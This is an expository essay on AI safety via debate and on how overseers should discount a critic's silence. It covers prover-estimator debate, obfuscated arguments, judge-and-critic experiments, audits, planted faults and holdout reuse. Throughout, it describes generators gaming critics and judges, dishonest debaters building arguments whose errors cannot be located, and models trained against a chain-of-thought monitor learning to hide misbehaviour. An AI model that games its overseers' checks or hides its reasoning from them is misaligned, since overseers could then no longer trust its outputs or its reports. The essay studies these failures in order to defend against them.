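*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The generator traces the function to show that the value is right. The critic then disputes one step of the trace, saying that a library call behaves differently. The generator cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge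 now only has to look up a version number, without reading the rest of the change.

### Why silence could be strong evidence

A reviewer in a revision loop gains nothing by holding out against a flawed draft, but a critic in a debate loses by staying silent about a fault that it could find and the judge would recognize. So when a capable critic stays silent, or argues and fails to persuade, there is probably no fault to show. The generator also has less reason to hide faults, because the critic is rewarded for learning to find them.

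This argument needs three assumptions:

- The critic can find the fault.
- The judge can recognize the fault when the critic shows it.
- Training has explored enough for the critic to play well. A critic that never tries a certain kind of objection never earns a reward for it, so it may not learn to use it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a published sketch of a safety case for debate also relies on assumptions about exploration and convergence.

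The first two assumptions limit what silence can be worth. Suppose the critic finds 95% of faults, the judge recognizes 95% of those, and the judge wrongly sides with the critic on 10% of correct answers. The miss rate is then about 10%, and the judge's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of about 9. If the critic finds only 60% of faults, the miss rate is 43% and the ratio is about 2. A stronger incentive to win doesn't help with faults the critic can't find.

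### Errors that neither side can locate

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe debates on physics questions, with people playing every role. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for either side to locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Suppose *N* is the product of two enormous primes. A quick test shows that *N* is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. The generator claims that *N* is prime anyway. It divides the possible factors up to √*N* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The critic knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but has to guess which one to challenge. The generator then splits the challenged range into ten more, and so on until the judge can check what is left. If three rounds were enough, the critic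 would reach the false claim in one debate out of 1,000, but a number this large would need hundreds of rounds.

Even with three rounds, the judge accepts 99.9% of false arguments of this form and all of the true ones, so the likelihood ratio of acceptance is about 1.001.

The critic can still tell the judge that there is an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct. The judge must then either believe such complaints and reject sound arguments, or ignore them and accept unsound ones.

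Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, since a judge might learn that searching for factors is a suspicious way to show that a number is prime. They were more worried by the physics debates, where they saw no obvious way to tell dishonest arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments were also long, and two of them had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. If 30 independent steps are each 99% certain, the conclusion is only 74% certain.

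A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its error is. It can repeatedly pick a claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argue that the claim supports the answer. A generator trained to win could therefore learn to do this without hiding any fault it knows about.

Earlier proofs that debate works assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always locate the error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that without this assumption, debate can be trusted only for arguments that are small enough for a random search to find a single error, or robust enough to fail only if they contain many errors. If a 1,000-step argument fails only when at least 100 steps are wrong, a critic that checks 20 steps at random will find an error in a failed argument at least 88% of the time.

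### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues build on the idea of robustness with a protocol in which the generator, or *prover*, still breaks its claim into subclaims. The critic, or *estimator*, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims and no longer has to find the false one. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the next round is about that subclaim.

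The prover gains points for getting the direction right and loses points for getting it wrong. The number of points depends on the gap between the estimator's earlier probability for the claim and the probability implied by its new ones. In the last round, the judge's ruling replaces the new probabilities. The prover also earns an initial reward when its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first estimate.

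In the example, the estimator assigns zero probability to *N* being prime and treats each of the ten ranges as equally likely to be the one containing a factor. Each claim that a range contains no factor is then 90% likely to be true, although the argument as a whole is certainly false. After further splits, the estimator gives 99% and then 99.9%. These figures are consistent, so the prover gains nothing along the way. At the end, the prover can bet that 99.9% is too low, but it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average of zero.

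The critic never points to an error here, but the generator still doesn't benefit. An overseer would look at the estimator's probability for the whole claim, because the lack of a specific objection would mean very little.

The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win if it can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is *stable*. It also guarantees that some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gains low using computation comparable to the prover's, even if the argument is unstable.

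Stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. Suppose that each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, and that the errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Errors would have to affect a quarter of the favourable studies to overturn this claim, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. An argument that fails if any one of its *q* subclaims fails has ρ = *q*.

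The protocol therefore handles obfuscation partly by rejecting delicate arguments, including correct ones. This produces more false alarms but fewer misses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the protocol for the rest. But the long physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano considered honest might well lose.

Other limits affect how much an overseer could conclude from a trained system:

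- The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but it constructs one by using the correct answers, which nobody has. It doesn't show that training would find it.
- The bound on the estimator's size grows with 2³*ᵍ*, where *g* is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.
- The guarantee against dishonest provers concerns average payoffs over many questions, so one debate proves little. Developers may need on the order of ρ*ᵈ* debates of *d* rounds to get a useful training signal, or about 1,000 debates when ρ = 4 and *d* = 5.
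- The theory treats the judge's rulings on the final, simplest claims as correct.

An earlier version also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers who became co-authors found and corrected it.

### Selecting answers that win debates

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested whether answers selected for winning debates are also more often correct. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which argued both sides with its reasoning mode off. The main judge, a weaker open model called Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no", and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

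The main results covered 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (proofs in Lean). The team chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5% and at most 60% of attempts. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500. The critic was instructed not to concede, so the equivalent of silence was the judge still saying "yes".

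With *J*(*s*, *c*) for the judge's score after reading solution *s* and critique *c*, the ideal selection is

$$\max_s \min_c J(s,c).$$

The critic looks for the most damaging critique of each solution, and the generator looks for the solution that best withstands critique. The team approximated both searches with best-of-*n* and could set *n* separately for each side.

Arcadia Alignment reports accuracy gains of "20-40%", presumably in percentage points, from best-of-10 selection. The results varied by task:

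- **Without a critic**, selection raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming questions, accuracy fell while the judge's score rose, which is overoptimization within 20 samples.
- **Adding a critique** reduced this overfitting on the programming questions and the Lean proofs. It lowered the judge's scores and raised accuracy.
- **Adding a rebuttal** raised accuracy further on the programming questions and the puzzles. On the Lean proofs it lowered accuracy and raised the judge's score.

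The team's summary that deeper debates resist judge hacking better is too general, because the second round made results worse on one of the three tasks. On the programming questions and puzzles, debate beat a control that gave the generator more thinking tokens, but it lost to that control on the Lean proofs.

### Why a fixed critic did as well

Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. Optimizing the generator against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimizing both sides.

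The fixed critic was stronger than it sounds because the team averaged the judge's scores for each solution over all 50 critiques in the pool. A follow-up analysis found that this averaging had a large effect, while choosing the most damaging critique added little except on programming questions with rebuttals. A developer who asked for only one critique would get a much noisier score.

The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, a better critic helped because it could compute an input that made the program fail. On another, even the best of ten critiques contained no working counterexample, and selecting critiques lowered accuracy.

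One of the "successful" counterexamples shows how loosely a judge may check. The program had to compute how long a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The critic chose a centre with two neighbours and said that the right answer was 4 and the program's was 6. The program does give 6, but the right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach a neighbour and then four on average to reach the other. Although the critic had found a real bug with a miscalculated answer, the judge's score still fell to 0.0, compared with 0.59 after a critique that offered no counterexample.

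These results don't show that a fixed critic would stay reliable under stronger optimization. Best-of-20 moves the generator a KL distance of only about 2, while the longest searches by Gao and colleagues reached about 10, and reinforcement learning can go further. Some of the curves with a critic had already started to bend down. Selection also treats each question separately, so the generator can't learn a trick on one question and use it on the next, as it can in training. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this difference.

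The experiment could also have missed a real benefit from optimizing the critic. It used few questions, and the estimates became noisier as the team selected more strongly. Accuracy was already close to its ceiling on two of the tasks, so a better critic could have improved it only slightly. A further test on 30 randomly chosen questions gave similar results, but it used the same kind of selection.

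### When critiques help a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues studied the verdicts without using them for selection or training. A stronger model answered 976 programming problems or 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A second copy of the model then agreed or disagreed with each answer and gave its reasons. After further speeches from both copies, a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the judge read the answer and the first copy's defence of it, with no critic.

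The approximate figures below follow from the shares of errors that Elasky and colleagues report.

| Debater and judge | Miss rate, defence only | Miss rate, first critique only | Miss rate, full debate | Likelihood ratio of acceptance, defence only → full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash (puzzles) | 49% | 25% | 22% | 2.0 → 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 61% | 30% | 33% | 1.6 → 2.9 |
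| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 70% | 49% | 47% | 1.4 → 2.1 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B (code) | 42% | 46% | 42% | 2.2 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 38% | 32% | 43% | 2.2 → 2.1 |

Debate made the judge's acceptance more informative in the first three pairs, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no detectable difference to overall performance in the last two. Almost all of the benefit came from the first critique. In the first three pairs, removing the later speeches left the judge's verdict unchanged 94% to 99% of the time.

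On the puzzles, both judges accepted more wrong answers after reading the generator's defence than when they read only the answer, so some of the fall in the miss rate came from undoing that harm. Opus 4.5 missed about 41% of wrong answers when it read only the answer and 49% when it also read the first critique. The critique still helped overall because it reduced the share of correct answers the judge rejected from 35% to about 1%. The gain for the larger Qwen pair also depended on the set-up. On macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers, the gain was 14 points with the original judge prompt, 7 with a simpler prompt, and 3 with a judge as large as the debaters.

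In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the other two pairs. When there was no critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts reviewed, but after a full debate it did so in only 31%. These rates are rough because the reviewer was a language model.

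In one example of what checking involves, a program had to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total *s*, and it wrongly treated any *s* of at least *n* as possible. Without a critic, the judge accepted the program. When the critic pointed out that the total can never be below 2*n* − 1, the judge worked through *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the smallest possible total was 5, and rejected the program.

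In the other, a program printed 4 for the input 0, where the right answer was 1. The critic named that input but misstated the program's output. The gpt-oss judge accepted the program with 99% confidence, citing a special case for 0 that the code did not contain. An overseer who read only the verdict would have thought the program was correct, even though the critic had found the fault.

The critic's agreement was also limited evidence. Based on the reported shares, critics agreed with about 22% of wrong answers in the Gemini pair and 53% in the gpt-oss pair, with the other pairs in between. Depending on the pair, critics were about 1.8 to 4.5 times as likely to agree with a correct answer as with a wrong one. In at least 85% of the reviewed cases where a critic agreed with a wrong answer, it had accepted the generator's framing of the problem and checked the answer only within that framing.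 Neither this experiment nor Arcadia Alignment's involved training critics to win debates, so neither tested the third assumption behind the case for silence.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the work, Elasky and colleagues advise developers to test whether the critic beats the judge on labelled examples before relying on debate.

### When debate made verdicts worse

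In an earlier experiment by the same group, judges accepted 90% of the wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they read only the answer. The experiment used BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, and the group blames the benchmark for the result. Its automated audit found problems with 57% of the 1,140 tasks. Under one specification, a series of dates had to include both endpoints, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote sensible programs and the judge accepted them, but the programs failed the test.

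Cases like this would make the miss rate look higher than it was. The group also argues that critics could exploit broken tests by correctly predicting that a sound program would fail them. That would lead judges to reject more answers, so it can't explain why they accepted more. The later experiments used other tasks and don't show how much of the 90% was real.

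## How an overseer should discount a clean critique record

An overseer usually receives a clean record with the outputs, the critic's verdicts and perhaps a miss rate from an earlier benchmark. None of these shows how many faults the critic missed after a developer optimized the model against it. The overseer has to find out how the record was produced, then have someone grade part of it without relying on the critic.

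### Finding out how the record arose

The developer can usually answer this from its own files.

| What the developer did with the critic's output | What to ask for | What to assume until somebody measures |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The critic's miss rate on the same kind of output | That miss rate still applies |
| Selected outputs | The number of drafts discarded | The miss rate per draft still applies, but the kept outputs may be mostly wrong on hard questions |
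| Revised outputs | Earlier drafts, the objections to them, and whether the loop could end without approval | The final silence is much weaker evidence than a first reading |
| Trained the generator | The length of training, and which other critics supplied rewards | Silence proves nothing (a likelihood ratio of 1) |

The assumptions in the last column are deliberately cautious. The self-judge in Zhou's experiment had a likelihood ratio of 1.07 after training, but the best judge in Wang's may still have had a ratio of about 2, so assuming 1 will sometimes be too pessimistic.

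The value of a clean record can depend heavily on how many drafts were discarded to get it. Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 outputs by generating new drafts for each question until the critic is silent. The critic misses 10% of flawed drafts and objects to 10% of correct ones. If this took 1,200 drafts, about 92% of all drafts were correct, and 99% of the kept outputs are. If it took 6,000, only about 8% of all drafts were correct, and only 45% of the kept outputs are. The critic was silent on all 1,000 outputs in both cases, so an overseer who sees only those outputs can't tell which case produced them.

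The overseer should also ask how the developer logged reviews that timed out, crashed or returned a malformed answer. *Maestro Order* (Aksu, 2026), a design for software that coordinates models and checkers, counts all of these as rejections. If a developer logs a crashed review as "no objections", some of the silence comes from a critic that never read the output.

### Grading a sample of the silent outputs

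The simplest and most useful measurement is to take a random sample of the outputs on which the critic was silent and grade them with a trusted check, such as an expert with enough time or a set of tests that nobody used during development. If 75 of 100 are correct, the overseer can estimate that 75% of all these outputs are correct, with a 95% interval of about 66% to 83%. This estimates directly the probability that the overseer would otherwise have to calculate with Bayes' rule, which requires the critic's miss rate.

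An overseer can estimate how much the critic's silence reveals by also grading some of the outputs that drew objections. Suppose the critic was silent on 860 of 1,000 outputs and objected to 140. If 75% of the silent outputs are correct, about 645 are correct and 215 are flawed. The overseer then grades 50 of the outputs that drew objections and finds 30 flawed, which suggests that about 84 of the 140 are flawed and 56 are correct. In total, about 701 outputs are correct and 299 are flawed. The critic missed 215 of the 299 flawed outputs, or 72%, so its silence had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favor of correctness. Silence therefore raised the probability that an output was correct from 70% to 75%.

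The sample has to be random, and the developer should not know which outputs are in it until the record is final. Otherwise the developer could give those outputs extra attention. Hiding the critic's verdict from the grader also helps, because the grader might check an output less carefully if it has already passed review.

If a grader misses 20% of flawed outputs and never rejects a correct one, then when it passes 75 of 100 outputs, only about 69 of the 100 are correct. In Rao and colleagues' study, language-model graders found far fewer wrong answers than mathematicians did, so the choice of grader can change the result more than sampling error does.

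An average can also be much higher than the accuracy of one part of the record. Suppose 900 outputs passed on the first reading and 100 passed only after many revisions. A random sample of 100 would include only about ten of the heavily revised ones. The overseer could instead grade 50 from each group. If 90% of the first group and 50% of the second are correct, the whole record is 86% correct, but that figure is far too high for someone deciding whether to rely on a heavily revised output.

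Random audits provide little evidence about rare faults. If all 100 sampled outputs are correct, up to about 3% of the record could still be flawed. To show that a dangerous fault occurs in fewer than one output in 10,000, a grader would need to check about 30,000 outputs without finding the fault.

Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both of a checker's error rates, with an interval, on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training. They suspect that audits on fixed sets of outputs understate how often a model in training finds errors it can exploit, but write that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Wang's experiment provides one such measurement for small models, in which the best judge's miss rate rose from 16% to 47%.

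### Planting faults

When faults are rare, an overseer can plant some in correct outputs and count how many the critic reports, much as OpenAI did with CriticGPT. If the critic catches all of 60 planted faults, its miss rate for such faults is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. A critic with a 5% miss rate would catch all 60 only 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰).

The result applies only to faults like those planted. A test with sixty swapped operators doesn't measure whether the critic would catch a misread specification, and in Mahmud's hardware benchmark the models missed about three times as many real bugs as operator changes. The difference is likely larger after optimization, because the faults left in the generator's outputs are disproportionately ones the critic misses.

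An overseer can narrow the gap by having the optimized generator write the flawed versions in its current style, or by taking faults from an archive of its older outputs. Faults found by auditing outputs the critic did not flag are unsuitable for estimating that critic's miss rate, because it has already missed all of them and the estimate would be close to 100% however good the critic was. They are useful for comparing possible replacements.

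The critic should get credit only for naming the planted fault, and it should also read the unaltered originals so that false alarms count against it. If the developer later trains the critic on the planted faults, the next test needs new ones.

### Testing a checker before training

A developer can look for wrong answers that a checker accepts before any generator can learn to produce them. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) does this with *fuzzing*, a software-testing method that generates many unusual inputs to find the ones a program mishandles. Ray's inputs are mostly wrong answers, such as an answer that contradicts itself or a program that passes the visible tests but fails others. Ray gives each input to the checker and to a stricter version of it. If the checker accepts an input that the stricter version rejects, the checker probably has a fault that the developer can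 fix.

Ray wrote deliberately careless checkers for the test. The arithmetic checker accepted the first number anywhere in the response and passed about 83% of wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers more exactly reduced it to zero. In 94 of 100 trials, a simple search using only the careless checker's verdicts took at most two tries to find a wrong answer that passed.

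Because Ray designed these faults, the percentages don't show how often real checkers fail. In a small test of existing tools, a public mathematics checker accepted 10 of 60 answers that were wrong by Ray's standard, which was stricter about how a response must state its final answer. Another tool accepted none, but it could read only 76% of the responses, while the first could read 90%. A checker for structured data also accepted no wrong answers, because it couldn't read any of the 80 test inputs. An overseer therefore can't interpret a miss rate of zero without a record of what the checker could read.

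Ray also points out that zero misses on the generated cases doesn't mean zero misses in general. Gupta and Joshi describe two results that support this. In one study, for 28.5% of sampled software tasks, a search that could keep trying found a known-incorrect program that passed the official tests, compared with 18.4% for a single attempt. In another, researchers retrained language-model judges to reject the trick inputs they had found, but a fresh search found new inputs that made the judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers. So testing before training can remove the easiest targets, but it can't replace an audit afterwards.

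### Why several critics are not several witnesses

Another option is to keep one critic out of selection, revision and training, and run it on the finished record. Suppose this *held-out critic* objects to 150 of 1,000 outputs that the original critic passed, and people confirm 60 of the objections. Then at least 6% of those outputs are flawed. The true figure could be much higher, since the held-out critic may have missed faults too. In Zhou's experiment, training against one judge also raised the miss rates of judges that weren't used in the training.

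Adding critics and multiplying their likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence if the critics tend to make the same errors. If nine judges each have a ratio of 1.5 and make independent errors, acceptance by all nine has a ratio of 38. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were far from independent. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

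Kohli measured how strongly the errors of each pair of judges correlated. If the average correlation among *k* judges is φ, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

independent ones. With *k* = 9 and φ = 0.39, this is about 2.2, the source of the estimate of "about two effective votes" that Gupta and Joshi repeat in their survey. Five judges already provided 1.96, and at this level of correlation even an unlimited number would provide only about 2.6.

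Two votes with a ratio of 1.5 would give a joint ratio of about 2.3, compared with 38 for nine. This conversion is rough, because *n*_eff describes how much averaging reduces error and isn't a likelihood ratio. Kohli's data allow a more direct calculation. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority verdict was right 72% of the time overall, so unanimity multiplied the odds that it was right by about 4.

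Some of these errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the nine judges provided only 2.7 effective votes even on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, because judges from the same family were only slightly more correlated than judges from different families. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Weighting the more accurate judges more heavily barely improved on a majority vote.

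These were classification tasks, and nobody had optimized anything against the judges, so the estimate may not carry over to critics of long proofs or programs. It still shows that an overseer can't assume critics err independently. In a simulation by Aksu, four checks raise the share of correct answers from 55% to 99.9%, but the simulation assumes that each check multiplies the odds in full. An overseer with a real panel can avoid this assumption by sampling the outputs that every critic passed and grading them with a trusted check.

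Checks that work in different ways are more likely to make different mistakes. Some checks depend less on how convincing an output looks, such as running a program, looking up a source, or having a judge commit to its own answer before it sees the generator's.

### Each use of a check spends some of its value

Suppose an audit finds flaws in 25 of 100 outputs, and the developer fixes them and asks the overseer to grade the same 100 again. A perfect score would show only that the developer fixed the reported flaws. The overseer needs to grade a fresh sample from the rest of the record.

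The same thing happens more gradually when a developer uses one set of test questions to compare versions of a generator. If 20 versions are each right 75% of the time and each answers 100 questions, the best will score about 83% on average. A developer who reports only the winner's score will overstate its accuracy by about 8 points.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, studied the harder case in which each new version depends on the answers to earlier queries. One of their arguments counts the possible answers. Suppose a set of test questions has a one-in-a-million chance of badly misstating the accuracy of a generator chosen without it. After *k* yes-or-no answers, there are 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and each could lead the developer to a different generator. The chance that the set badly misstates the final generator's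 accuracy can therefore be as high as 2ᵏ in a million. This limit is about 0.1% after ten answers and more than 100% after twenty, when it no longer guarantees anything.

Answers that the developer could have predicted cost less. If at most two of the twenty answers can be "fail", there are only 211 possible sequences, and the limit is about 0.02%. Dwork and colleagues use this idea to build a *reusable holdout*:

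1. The developer evaluates a version on its own training data and submits the result.
2. A program compares this with the result on the hidden test data.
3. If the two are close, the program returns only the training result, so the developer learns that they agree and little else.
4. If they differ by more than a noisy threshold, the program returns the hidden result with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
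5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The number of queries can then grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of mismatches grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a related proposal for confirming scientific hypotheses before publication, treats the cap on mismatches as the method's main limitation.

These growth rates are of little use for judging a set of ordinary size. By the formula in the 2015 paper, an overseer needs about 1.4 million hidden examples to keep 100 answers within 10 percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of one mismatch, though Dwork and colleagues chose simple bounds over tight ones. A second method in the paper returns only "pass" or "fail" and needs about 650 examples for the same purpose, by the counting argument. An overseer with a few hundred graded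 questions should release as little information as possible, log every use, and replace the set after it has exposed a problem or two.

This theory deals with luck in a particular sample, and new questions can replace a sample the developer has used up. But new questions don't help if the grader has a blind spot. A generator trained on that grader's verdicts may learn to exploit the blind spot on every question. A new sample graded the same way would then look just as good, so the overseer needs a different kind of check.

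The same problem affects monitors that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), because penalizing the model for what the monitor flags can teach it to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop misbehaving. As of September 2026, OpenAI's practice is to withhold the chain of thought from the graders it uses in training.

Critics need repeated testing too. Aksu's design, which has been tested only in simulation, re-estimates each checker's likelihood ratio whenever spot checks or later events reveal which outputs were correct. As the ratio approaches 1, the system gives the checker less weight and brings in checkers it had held back. A falling ratio can also just mean that the critic has become stale, so somebody should count the remaining faults before replacing the critic.

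### How much evidence a passed check adds

Audits estimate the quality of a whole record. To judge a single claim, an overseer can sometimes use checks whose miss rate has a known limit no matter how the model behaves. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a rule for deciding when a person has seen enough of these checks to accept a claim.

Let *q* be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check, even if the model adapts its answers to everything earlier in the review. The evidence score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/*q*. If a check fails, the overseer rejects the claim and the review ends. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim to at most 5%, the overseer accepts only when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20. This takes 5 passed checks at *q* = 0.5, since 2⁵ = 32, and 14 at *q* = 0.8.

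The proof works like a bet at fair odds. Suppose the claim is false and the evidence currently stands at *M*. If the check passes, which happens with probability at most *q*, the evidence becomes *M*/*q*. Otherwise it becomes 0. The average after the check is therefore at most *M*, however cleverly the model answers. A gambler who starts with 1 unit in such a game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds even if the person decides after each check whether to continue.

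Everything depends on a limit *q* that really does hold against an adaptive model. Zhang and colleagues give three ways to get one:

- **An exact checker**, such as a proof assistant.
- **A random choice from a complete list.** Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet and checks one at random. If there are *J* requirements and at least one fails, the check finds a failure with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the model says.
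- **A randomized test.** To check a claim that the matrices *A* and *B* multiply to give *C*, a person can pick a random vector *x* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. If the claim is false, the two differ at least half the time, so *q* = 0.5.

If a person may make mistakes but does a check correctly with probability at least *c*, the limit becomes 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). With *c* = 0.9, a check with *q* = 0.5 has a limit of 0.55, and the person needs six checks instead of five. More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail by mistake. If a person does each check correctly 98% of the time and the model always answers properly, a true claim is guaranteed only about a 90% chance of surviving 5 checks, and about 75% for 14. A schedule with 100 requirements would need more than 300 random checks at *c* = 0.9, which is hardly practical.

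The rule limits how often the person accepts a false claim, but if most of the model's claims are false, a large share of the claims the person accepts can still be false.

A revised answer is a new claim and needs a new review. If a model submits ten false drafts and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 50%. An overseer who expects up to ten drafts could allow each a 0.5% chance of passing, which takes eight checks per draft at *q* = 0.5.

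The *q* of an ordinary language-model critic is unknown, and good test results don't establish it. Zhang and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 science questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6% of the answers, or 9% when Sonnet received extra strategic advice. Setting *q* to 0.09 would suggest that two passes are enough, but these tests covered only two ways of arguing. A model trained against Haiku might find arguments that Haiku accepts almost every time.

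Even the average can change completely with harder questions. When Sonnet answered the science questions honestly, Haiku accepted 67% of its correct first answers without a change and 15% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 4.5. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 0.8. Haiku's acceptance there was no evidence that an answer was correct, and may even have been slight evidence that it was wrong.

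The philosopher Deborah Mayo has a more general form of this idea, called *severe testing*. On her view, passing a test supports a claim only if the test would very probably have exposed any faults in the claim. Five passed checks at *q* = 0.5 meet this standard well, since a false claim would have had at least a 97% chance of failing one or more of them. A critic's silence after the generator has trained against it may not meet the standard, because a flawed output might have drawn the same silence. Mayo also asks how people arrived at their data, since a result found by searching until it appeared has passed a weaker test than the same result on a first attempt. The count of discarded drafts provides that information for a clean record.

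### Whether the discount is worth its cost

The discount applies only to a critic's silence, so a good critic is still useful. An overseer can check each of its objections, and the developer can use them to improve the generator. The overseer can also check a sample of the outputs the critic didn't object to. If the sample shows that the critic's silence is as informative as it was before the optimization, the overseer can drop the cautious assumption.

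The objection has some merit for small audits. If all 20 sampled outputs are correct, the overseer can conclude with 95% confidence only that at least 86% of the record is correct. An excellent critic would get too little credit until someone graded more outputs.

The more serious objection is the time that review takes. CriticGPT's human reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, so 100 would take about 83 hours. However, a sample of 100 gives nearly the same interval for a record of a million outputs as for one of 10,000, so the review time per output falls as the record grows. A bad record can also be exposed with fewer reviews. If 95% of the outputs were correct, three or more errors among the first ten would occur only about 1% of the time. An overseer who found that many, and had planned to check the results after ten reviews, could stop there and send the record back.

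Research proofs are much harder to audit, since each may take an expert days. Checking ten proofs and finding them all correct would show only that at least 74% of the record is correct. An expert who has time to check so few may learn more from reading the theorem statements if the proofs are formal, or, if they are informal, the steps that a reviewer objected to in one draft but not the next.
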